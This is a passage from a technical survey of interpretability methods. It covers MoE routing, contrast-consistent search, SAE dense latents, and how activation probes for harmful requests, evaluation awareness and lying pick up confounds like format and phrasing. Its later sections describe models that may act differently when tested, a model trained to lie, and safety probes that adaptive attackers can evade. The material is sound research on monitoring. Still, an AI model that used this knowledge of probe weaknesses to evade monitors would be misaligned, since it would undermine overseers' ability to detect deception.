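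Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, likewise reported that indentation in code always went to the same experts. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, did find experts that preferred certain domains, but noted that domains differ in their vocabulary. They measured an expert's specialisation in a token as the share of that token's occurrences that the router sends to that expert. One expert, especially active on books, specialised in family words such as "daughter" and "husband". Another processed mainly non-alphabetic symbols and letters from scripts such as Cyrillic and Devanagari, so the group of tokens it receives reflects writing systems.

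Routing depends on context as well as token identity. Wang and colleagues put "apple" into an everyday text and into one about programming. In gpt-oss-20b, the two occurrences shared most of their experts in the first layer but fewer in later ones. They suggest that OpenMoE's router ignored context because the model had too little training. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in models with very small experts, 86% of the experts used for the same token differed when the context had a different meaning. In DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, words that express doubt about the current strategy, such as "probably" and "attempt", mostly went to a small set of experts, according to *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025).

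Experts seem to combine many unrelated specialities, even though their use depends on context. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) took the 20 SAE latents that best predicted the use of each expert and grouped them by meaning. An expert with a single domain would have all 20 in one group. In gpt-oss-20b they fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 for random latents, so each expert's specialities seem only slightly more coherent than chance.

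Context also includes format. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, Wang and colleagues found that a difficult exam question and an article about the Wimbledon tennis tournament activated nearly the same experts while the model was reading them. The difference grew once the model began to answer the question. Removing the chat template, the fixed markers around a user's message, made the experts activated by unrelated prompts less similar.

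Zhou, Zheng and colleagues tested in November 2026 whether vocabulary alone explains the differences between domains (*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*). They examined individual neurons inside the experts of six models, using nine groups of text covering chat, maths, medicine, Chinese and code. For each group, they selected the 6.25% of neurons in every layer that contributed most to the output, taking the router's weights into account. Two samples from the same group shared 58–74% of these neurons, while different groups shared only 15–24%.

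They then repeated the comparison using only tokens that occurred in all the groups, so that every domain had the same vocabulary. In OLMoE, where the effect was largest, the results were:

| Tokens | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.33% | 23.68% | 50.65 points |
| Shared types only | 85.66% | 48.24% | 37.42 points |

The overlap between domains doubled, so vocabulary explains part of the difference. But about 74% of the original difference remained in this model, and 82–91% remained in the other five. The models thus use different neurons for the same tokens in different domains.

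This partly supports both sides but doesn't settle the dispute over routing. The overlap concerns neurons within experts, so it could be low even if two domains used the same experts. The control also uses only 6 to 11 kinds of token per model, which cover 9–16% of the text. In a separate analysis, experts with many neurons specific to a domain tended to receive more of that domain's tokens, with typical correlations of 0.37 to 0.67.

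The nine groups also differ in format, so the remaining difference isn't purely one of subject. For the same kind of content, multiple-choice questions and open-ended text shared 35% of their most important neurons on average, while two samples in the same format shared 61–67%.

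## How unsupervised searches for truth and for features find other properties

Clustering without labels tends to recover whichever factor accounts for the most variance. Two other unsupervised methods have more specific targets. Contrast-consistent search is designed to find truth by its logical properties, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed to find features that are rarely active. Both still depend heavily on variance, so they can find unintended properties that account for much of it.

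### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model represents as true even when its answers are false. Human labels are a problem here because people may not know the right answer, or may share a misconception that the model has learned from them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe without labels:

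1. Write each yes/no question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One member of this contrast pair is true and the other is false.
2. Record the last token's activation for both versions.
3. Subtract the mean of all "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Without this step, the most obvious difference within each pair would be its final word.
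4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second measures confidence, since one of them should be close to 0. A probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly consistent, and one that always outputs 0 gets a perfect confidence score, so the method needs both terms. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for two outputs of 0.5.

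Burns and colleagues expected this loss to single out truth because a statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. They thought few other features in a language model would have this structure.

In early tests on five models and ten datasets, CCS answered an average of 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, and 83.7% for a classifier trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80% to 71%, while that of CCS stayed above 80%.

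### Every yes/no property fits the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth has no special status under this loss. Take any yes/no property of a question, such as whether a film review mentions a dog, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

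The second term is zero because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The loss is therefore as low as possible, even though the probe only detects whether the review mentions a dog.

A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. Any probe's answers can be reversed on a chosen set of questions by replacing both outputs p with 1 − p on those questions. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because the original formula rewards outputs near 0 and not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this asymmetry by using the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.01 in both cases. With the corrected loss, for any probe and any other way of sorting the questions into two answers, there is a second probe that sorts them that way and has exactly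 the same loss.

As the researchers acknowledge, the theorems don't show that CCS will find such probes in practice, because they cover all conceivable probes, whereas CCS trains a linear one. To report whether a review mentions dogs, a linear probe would have to score the "Yes" version higher for reviews that mention them and the "No" version higher for reviews that don't. It can do this only if the activations contain that combination of property and answer.

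### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in three models, including Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They compared CCS with two simpler methods that use the same pairs. One applies PCA to the difference between the two activations in each pair and splits the questions at zero on the first component. The other sorts the differences into two clusters with k-means. They ran every method from 50 random starting points.

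The first experiment tested whether CCS, PCA and k-means could tell positive film reviews from negative ones using Chinchilla's activations. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. All three methods identified the sentiment well without these words, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) once the words were added. PCA and k-means then sorted the prompts mostly by the added word. CCS's results varied with its starting point, and a substantial number of its probes identified the word with 100% accuracy. A classifier trained with labels could still find the sentiment in the activations.

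Next, Farquhar and colleagues inserted a more realistic distraction, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The unsupervised methods then mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The methods may not have found a representation of her opinion, however. As the researchers point out, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the answer at the end of the prompt.

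In a third experiment, the task was to choose the topic of a text. The prompt never stated Alice's opinion on that text, but the worked examples showed her giving wrong answers for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for these texts, while still answering correctly on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate.

The inserted distractions didn't always mislead the methods. When Chinchilla sorted texts by topic, the right answer was more prominent than "Banana" or "Shed", and PCA and k-means still found it. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was also less affected by the added words, and Alice had to state her view several times before the methods followed it. With the original T5, however, CCS went wrong even without an inserted distraction. Half of the texts in the topic experiment with Alice were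 about companies, and the CCS probes seem to have learned mostly whether a text was about a company. The choice of texts probably made this feature large.

CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. This suggests that the consistency requirement adds little and that most of the success comes from using contrast pairs.

Farquhar and colleagues propose their modified prompts as sanity checks for future methods. An analyst inserts a feature unrelated to truth, then measures how well the method predicts that feature and how well it predicts the right answer. A method that passes may still fail on a distraction that nobody thought to insert. Farquhar and colleagues also expect that stricter logical requirements will not be enough to identify the model's own knowledge, because a simulated character's beliefs can be just as consistent.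 They doubt Burns's suggestion that a model would contain only a few such truth-like features, which people could check one by one, because a model trained on internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many groups.

### Why the loss favours large differences

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why CCS behaves so much like PCA. Let X and Y be the components of the two activations in a pair along some direction. After the normalisation in step 3, both have a mean of zero, so the variance of their difference is

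Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

Large components make the first two terms large and allow confident outputs. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, as consistency requires. A direction that gives a low CCS loss therefore tends to be one along which the differences vary a lot, which is also what PCA looks for. Training favors such directions because it starts from small weights and changes them fastest where the variance is large, although in principle a probe could use a direction with little variance equally well by giving it large weights.

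The word "Banana" can affect the difference between the two members of a pair even though it appears in both. Laurito and colleagues suggest that this is because the model also represents combinations of features, such as the added word together with the answer. Suppose that along some direction the "positive" version exceeds the "negative" one by 5 units in "Banana" prompts and by 3 in "Shed" prompts. Normalising over the whole dataset subtracts the average difference of 4. This leaves +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", so the sign shows which word was added rather than which answer is true.

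Their remedy is to normalise within clusters. They average the two activations in each pair, cluster these averages, and apply step 3 separately in each cluster. If the clusters match the added words, the method subtracts 5 in one and 3 in the other, which removes the difference between them. The difference between true and false should remain, because every pair contains one true and one false version, so the effect of truth cancels out in the averages and doesn't influence the clustering. This resembles centring by language, except that the groups come from the data instead of from labels.

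The table shows the accuracy on film reviews in Mistral-7B.

| Distraction | Method | Usual normalisation | Within clusters | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Normalising within clusters helped greatly in three of the four cases, but the results still fell short of the labelled classifier's. The distractions were weaker than in the earlier study. Few CCS probes in Mistral-7B followed Alice's stated opinion, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the result about companies in any of the three models. Like centring by language, normalising within clusters also removes part of the target property if that property correlates with the groups, for example if most reviews in one cluster are positive.

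The wording of the prompt also affects how well these methods work. On a set of true and false claims, PCA was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 79% with an added instruction to take each claim literally and avoid common myths. Normalising within clusters changed neither figure. The classifier trained on labels reached 81% with both prompts, so the activations contained the information either way. The instruction may only have made it more prominent.

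Even a method without labels relies on people for some information about truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes a similar method, which finds the main direction of the differences between paired statements. People must know that the two statements in each pair differ in truth value, though not which is true. They also need further information to decide which end of the direction means "true", because the method doesn't determine this. CCS has the same ambiguity, and Burns and colleagues resolved it in their tests by choosing whichever reading was more accurate. Size also matters in the 2026 method, because pairs with longer differences count for more.

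Another option is to add some labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) combines unlabelled examples of a hard task with labelled examples of an easier one. The labelled examples could help distinguish truth from competing features, provided the model represents truth the same way in both tasks.

### Why SAEs favour large and frequent signals

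SAEs don't look for any particular concept, but their training also favours large factors. In the type that Google DeepMind uses, the loss for an activation x and its reconstruction x̂ is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active latents)

where λ sets the price of each active latent. Activating a latent is worthwhile whenever it reduces the squared error by more than λ. Suppose that λ is 1, that one property shifts every activation by 10 units in one direction or the other, and that a rare concept shifts one activation in 10,000 by the same amount. Representing either is worth the price, because each use saves 100 and costs 1. But leaving out the common property adds 100 to the average error, while leaving out the rare concept adds only 0.01. If the dictionary has too few latents for everything, the rare concept is more likely to be missing.

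Training SAEs on narrower data can change which features they learn. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that SAEs trained on broad data use their limited latents for frequent, generic patterns. They instead trained SAEs on Gemma-2 activations from 195,000 clinical questions and answers. More of the latents represented medical concepts, and reconstruction and interpretability improved.

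The penalty also doesn't stop individual latents from being active most of the time. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025) that the penalty depends only on the average number of active latents. An average of 50 per token could come from 5,000 latents each active on 1% of tokens, or from 50 that are always active. In practice, most latents are rarely active, but some, called dense latents, are active on 10–50% of tokens.

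### Evidence that dense latents reflect the model

Dense latents are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them, and many researchers regarded them as a flaw of SAE training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether they are such a flaw on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of an SAE's dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of the same number of other latents, dense latents appeared as before. Training for longer didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

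The density therefore comes from a particular part of the activations, not from a quirk of training that would recur on any data. But the experiment doesn't show that each dense latent has its own meaning. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, found that SAEs with different random starting points agreed on the space that these latents span but not on the individual latents. Any set of directions that spans the space can reconstruct it, and when most of the latents are active, the sparsity penalty does little to favour one set over another.

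Most dense latents also come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent can't take negative values, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues then sorted the dense latents in every layer of Gemma 2 2B with automatic tests.

| Kind | Test | Where common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Early layers for sentences and paragraphs, all layers for the whole text |
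| Context binding | Strengthening the latent steers the model's continuation towards the matching topic in over 75% of changed cases | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Over 20% of the latent's input weights lie along directions that barely affect the next token | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most start with the same character | Last layer |
| Part of speech | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs predict when it is active (score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance) | Early layers |
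| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the first component | Various layers |

Several of these are nuisance factors from earlier sections. Position is relevant to almost every prediction, because predicting a full stop, for example, requires information about how far into the sentence the current token is. It therefore makes sense for position latents to be active so often. The paragraph latents seem to track real paragraphs, since adding line breaks for formatting didn't affect them.

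The meaning of context-binding latents seems to change from text to text. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues strengthened one latent or the other while the model was writing, then had a second language model judge which topic the continuation matched. For the best pairs, the judge was undecided in 2–5% of cases when given examples from the same text as a guide, compared with 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. The latents may mark whichever topic is active, although the researchers can't rule out that they represent a general property that is hard to describe.

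"Nullspace" directions have almost no direct effect on the model's final step, which computes a score for every possible next token. They can still affect the predictions because the model rescales the whole activation just before that step. A large component in one of these directions makes the activation longer, so the rescaling shrinks everything else and makes the predictions less certain. Removing one pair of nullspace latents made the predictions more certain, and the effect was much smaller when the rescaling was held fixed. About 40% of the dense latents in layer 25 were nullspace latents, and another 20% were alphabet latents, which raise or lower the scores of tokens such as those starting with "R".

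High variance helps explain why SAEs learn some dense latents, but it is not enough to explain most of them. One pair of dense latents reconstructed most of the first principal component, though nobody could say what it meant. The other dense latents did not lie mainly in the first five components.

The six kinds cover less than half of all dense latents in a single model. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of several rarer features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports results for a related tool, which reconstructs the outputs of a model's feed-forward parts instead of its activations. Six of the tool's ten densest features, out of 30 million, had plausible interpretations, such as commas, line breaks and words that carry content. This is a higher proportion, but the sample is small. Training left these signals dense, even though it could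 have split them into rarer ones with so many features available.

### The case for removing them

Smith and colleagues took the opposite approach and changed the training so that dense latents don't form. For a latent that is active on a fraction f of tokens, they replaced the usual penalty, which is proportional to f, with one proportional to

f · (1 + f/f₀)

where f₀ is the frequency at which the extra term becomes as large as the usual one. With f₀ = 0.1, a latent active on 1% of tokens pays only a tenth more than before, but one active on half of them pays six times as much. In tests on Gemma 2 9B, this removed nearly all dense latents and made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Interpretability, weighted by how often each latent is active, stayed about the same or improved.

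The researchers were unsure whether the penalty on dense latents was an improvement. Some dense latents might represent real properties that people haven't yet learned to interpret, and the penalty might just split them into pieces. With f₀ = 0.1, one latent active on half of all tokens has a penalty of 3, while two latents each active on a quarter have a combined penalty of 1.75. Training can therefore lower the penalty by splitting a dense latent in two, even if neither half is easier to understand.

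The interpretability scores don't settle the matter either. They measure how well a language model can describe a latent from sample texts and then use that description to predict where else the latent is active. This works well for a latent that responds to commas. But Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that descriptions of a context-binding latent became vague when the samples came from different texts, so such a latent would score badly even if the model being studied uses it.

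Sparsity also matters. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an SAE with 100 active latents per token that had dozens of dense, mostly uninterpretable latents. In an SAE with 20 active latents per token, the densest latents were less of a concern. Some dense latents may therefore be a side effect of allowing too many latents to be active at once, while others reflect signals that the model carries at most tokens.

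Google DeepMind has since added a penalty of this kind when training the SAEs it released for its Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the penalty eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. Signals such as position presumably remain in those models' activations, so the absence of a dense latent for position in these SAEs doesn't show that position has little effect. The position signal may be spread over many rarer latents or left in the reconstruction error.

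## When classifiers trained on activations read the wrong property

Training on labels keeps a large nuisance factor from misleading a classifier, unless that factor is correlated with the label. The classifier may then learn the nuisance factor instead of the intended property. Researchers have found this confounding in probes for harmful requests, for lies, and for whether a model can tell that it is being tested.

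### How a correlated factor takes over

Linear discriminant analysis, which Chang and colleagues used to find the directions that separate languages, also provides a simple classifier. Suppose two classes have mean activations μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix Σ within each class. The classifier's weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

The classifier multiplies each coordinate of an activation by its weight, adds the results, and compares the sum with a threshold halfway between the two classes. If the coordinates vary independently within each class, each weight is the difference between the class means on that coordinate divided by the variance within the classes.

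In the two-axis example from the first section, English prompts average +10 on axis 1 and French ones −10. Arithmetic averages +1 on axis 2 and summaries −1, and each axis has noise with a variance of 1. Suppose now that 95% of the arithmetic prompts are in English and 95% of the summaries are in French. On axis 1, arithmetic then averages 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, and summaries average −9. The variance on this axis within each task is 10² − 9² = 19 from language and 1 from noise, so the weights are

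axis 1: 18 / 20 = 0.9

axis 2: 2 / 1 = 2

Axis 2 has the larger weight, but language shifts axis 1 by 10 units and the task shifts axis 2 by only 1. Language contributes 9 points to the score in one direction or the other, and the task contributes 2. The classifier therefore labels nearly every English prompt as arithmetic and nearly every French one as a summary. These labels are correct for 95% of the training data but only 50% of a balanced test set. That 50% is an average of very uneven results, since the classifier gets almost all English arithmetic right and almost all French arithmetic wrong.

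If the training data are balanced, both tasks have the same mean on axis 1, so that axis has a weight of zero, however much it varies with language. The accuracy is then 84%. The table shows the cases in between. The weight of axis 2 is 2 in every row.

| Training prompts in the task's usual language | Weight of axis 1 | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 84% |
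| 75% | 0.13 | 87% | 79% |
| 90% | 0.43 | 91% | 56% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 95% | 50% |

As the correlation grows, the classifier looks better on similar data while it gets worse at identifying the task.

Correlation therefore misleads this classifier even when the nuisance factor is small, whereas large variance alone does not. If language shifted axis 1 by 1 unit, as much as the task shifts axis 2, a 95% correlation would lower the balanced accuracy from 84% to 75%. The nuisance factor's size matters most when the correlation is perfect. If all the arithmetic were in English and all the summaries in French, the weights would be 20 and 2, so the classifier would rely almost entirely on language, the larger factor.

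Most of the probes discussed below use logistic regression, which fits the probability of each label. In the example with a 95% correlation, it would give axis 1 a weight of only about 0.29 and classify about 66% of balanced data correctly. The error is smaller than with the linear discriminant but has the same cause.

### Evaluation awareness or benchmark format

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises tests might behave better during them than in ordinary use. Several research groups have trained probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones and taken high accuracy as evidence of this ability. But their test prompts mostly came from benchmarks, which often use fixed layouts such as multiple choice, while their ordinary prompts were free-form requests.

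Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two properties with a balanced design that includes every combination of context and format:

| Context | Benchmark format | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of dialogues |
| Ordinary use | User requests rewritten as multiple-choice or word problems | User requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

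Length was another possible confounder, since the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user requests. Devbunova therefore selected 1,076 user requests whose lengths matched those of the benchmark questions.

She trained probes in two ways on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Single-contrast training, the usual method, compares benchmark questions with free-form user requests, so format and context always vary together. Paired training uses all four groups. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation at layer 24.

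| Prompts | Single-contrast | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue lines from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

When trained on a single contrast, the probe classified almost all the reformatted user requests as evaluations. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone without changing their format had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to format rather than tone.

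The result shows that high accuracy on the usual data is no evidence that a classifier detects anything beyond format. The 94.5% isn't necessarily an error in every sense, though. A user request rewritten as a multiple-choice question does look like a test, and a model that could recognise tests might well treat it as one. The label is based on where the prompt came from, which the model can't know.

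The success of paired training is also hard to interpret because the test prompts came from the same four groups as the training prompts, so the probe could have learned to recognise each source. The dialogue lines were shorter than the other prompts, and the opening line of a conversation gives little sign that it belongs to a test. Identifying all these lines as evaluations therefore probably requires recognising the dataset. A stronger test would be to train the probe on some benchmarks and user collections and test it on others, with both formats in each.

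A balanced design can also require a lot of data, because each additional factor with two values doubles the number of combinations. Where some combinations are impossible to collect, an analyst can instead try to erase the nuisance factor from the activations, though this has a drawback that the next section describes.

### Harmful requests or familiar phrasing

Probes for harmful requests seemed reliable in early studies, with accuracies near 100%. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, reproduced these results in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on last-token activations from one collection of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same collections.

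A random split of this kind preserves any correlation between the label and each collection's writing style. Testing on datasets that were not used in training is more demanding. Probes trained on the harmless collection Alpaca and one of two harmful collections were tested on three other datasets. They still recognised 79–95% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, but they identified at most 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 43% in AdvBench, and some probes identified almost none. Probes did no better on larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, they identified 13% or 0.5% of the HarmBench requests, depending on which harmful collection was used for training.

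Wang and colleagues also used a text-only baseline, a classifier that receives the prompt's words but no activations. It counted single words and short word sequences, and its accuracy on prompts from the same collections was 84–100%, mostly above 95%. High accuracy on these data is therefore no evidence that a probe detects anything beyond wording. But the baseline doesn't show that the probe relies on the same words, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

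To test the role of meaning directly, the researchers made "cleaned" versions of the harmful datasets. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content with something harmless and kept the grammar and length the same, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes should have classified the cleaned prompts as harmless, but they classified most of them as harmful. Their accuracy was only 8–37%, which is 63–91 percentage points lower than on the original prompts.

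GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, which remained harmless. The table gives the accuracy on AdvBench for probes trained with Alpaca.

| Model | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The recovery suggests that the probes were detecting the phrasing of the harmful datasets rather than harm. On its own, it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe that classified every unfamiliar prompt as harmless would also do well in the last column. Ruling this out would require paraphrasing the harmful originals too and checking that the probe still detects them. It might not, because on the held-out datasets the probes missed most harmful requests written in unfamiliar ways.

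Single words also caused false alarms. The probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, that contained alarming words.

### Inputs longer than those in training

A nuisance factor can also cause errors if it hardly varies in the training data, because the probe then cannot learn to ignore it. Google DeepMind had this problem with text length when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash did not generalise to long ones.

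Pooling explains much of the difficulty. Suppose a probe gives each harmful token a score of +5 and every other token −1, and classifies a prompt as harmful if the mean is above zero. A harmful passage of 50 tokens in a prompt of 200 gives a mean of +0.5, so the probe detects it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the same passage gives a mean of −0.97, and the probe misses it. Probes that learn how much weight to give each token instead raised too many false alarms on long inputs.

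The researchers' main remedy, MultiMax, takes the highest score instead of an average:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation of token j after a small neural network has transformed it, and each vₕ is a learned direction. For each direction, the probe takes the highest value across all tokens, then adds up these values. Harmless text can no longer dilute a harmful passage, however long the input is.

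But this score is a maximum, so it tends to rise with the length of the text. If one harmless token in 100,000 exceeded the threshold by chance, a harmless prompt of 200 tokens would trigger a false alarm 0.2% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost 10% of the time. A second design reduces the influence of single tokens by averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average. Kramár and colleagues tested for missed attacks and false alarms, using long attacks and long samples of ordinary traffic that the probes had not seen in training.

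The new designs handled long inputs better than averaging did, but generalising broadly also required diverse training data. Training directly on long inputs gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the uncertain cases, about 8%, to Flash lowered the error rate further. Google's Gemini now uses probes informed by this work. They remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt their prompts to get past them.

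### Truth or the expected answer

Researchers often train truth probes on situations where the model is supposed to tell the truth, so the true answer is also the expected answer in every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game. The system prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Every prompt assigns new letters to the two answers, so a probe can't succeed by predicting which letter the model will produce.

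On ally trials, labelling activations by the true bit or by the expected answer gives exactly the same labels, and therefore the same probe. On rival trials the two labels are opposite. Jayabahu measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a complete reversal. Because swapping the labels reverses every comparison, the two AUROCs on rival trials must add up to one:

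AUROC(truth) + AUROC(expected answer) = 1

When the expected answer is the opposite of the true one, a truth probe with an AUROC far below 0.5 predicts the expected answer very well. The low score does not by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Jayabahu found such a reversal after training Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals on every test trial. A probe trained on final-layer activations from ally trials had a truth AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same rival trials, so the activations still contained the true bit. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the study doesn't separate the effect of the extra examples from the effect of including rival trials. However, no number of ally trials could have shown which of the two labels a probe was using.

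Perfect aliasing makes a reversal possible but doesn't guarantee one. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and the ally-trained probes for these models still had truth AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The experiment also doesn't show that a probe can find what a model believes, because the prompt states the bit and the probe may just detect a copy of it. When the model had to work out the bit, none of the setups made it lie reliably.

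Training a new probe for every condition can produce a similar confusion. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 system prompts and compared separate probes, each trained on the ally trials for one prompt, with a single frozen probe from a reference prompt. The separate probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as though some prompts had reversed the representation of truth. The frozen probe's ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one prompt, the separate probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both were perfect on ally trials.

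The retrained probe was the more informative one in the experiments on removing language, because those experiments tested whether any information remained. Here the question is whether a representation has changed between conditions. Training a new probe for each condition can't show this, because the probe changes too.

### Lies, role-play and recitation

In more realistic settings, truth is correlated with several other properties. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth or deception on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist. The 8,916 answers came from Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model normally says as a helpful assistant, even if it fitted the character.

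Most of the probes distinguished well between the true answers the model gave as an assistant and the false ones it gave in character. But a probe could have predicted the label from the system prompt alone. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's system prompt, so that only the answers differed.

They also built three datasets in which truth goes against another property:

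- Likelihood: worked examples reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give a false answer than a true one.
- Character's belief: the system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, but doesn't tell the model to express it.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer has round brackets and the wrong one has square brackets.

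The table shows AUROCs for truth in Llama 3.3 70B, with the probes named by their training data.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
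| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Two of the earlier probes fell below chance when the system prompt no longer revealed the label. On the compliance test, all five probes in the table ranked wrong answers in the brackets the instructions asked for above correct answers in other brackets. Following instructions normally goes along with telling the truth, and these probes seem to have learned a mixture of the two.

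The new probe was trained on the same kind of data as the one in the first row, true and false statements about simple facts. The main addition was a set of questions where the system prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly. A true answer to these questions disobeys the instruction and is very unlikely, so the probe can't use compliance or likelihood in place of truth. Its perfect scores on the tests for those two properties are unsurprising, because its training separated them from truth. Its high score with character prompts is better evidence that it reads truth, since its training included no such prompts.

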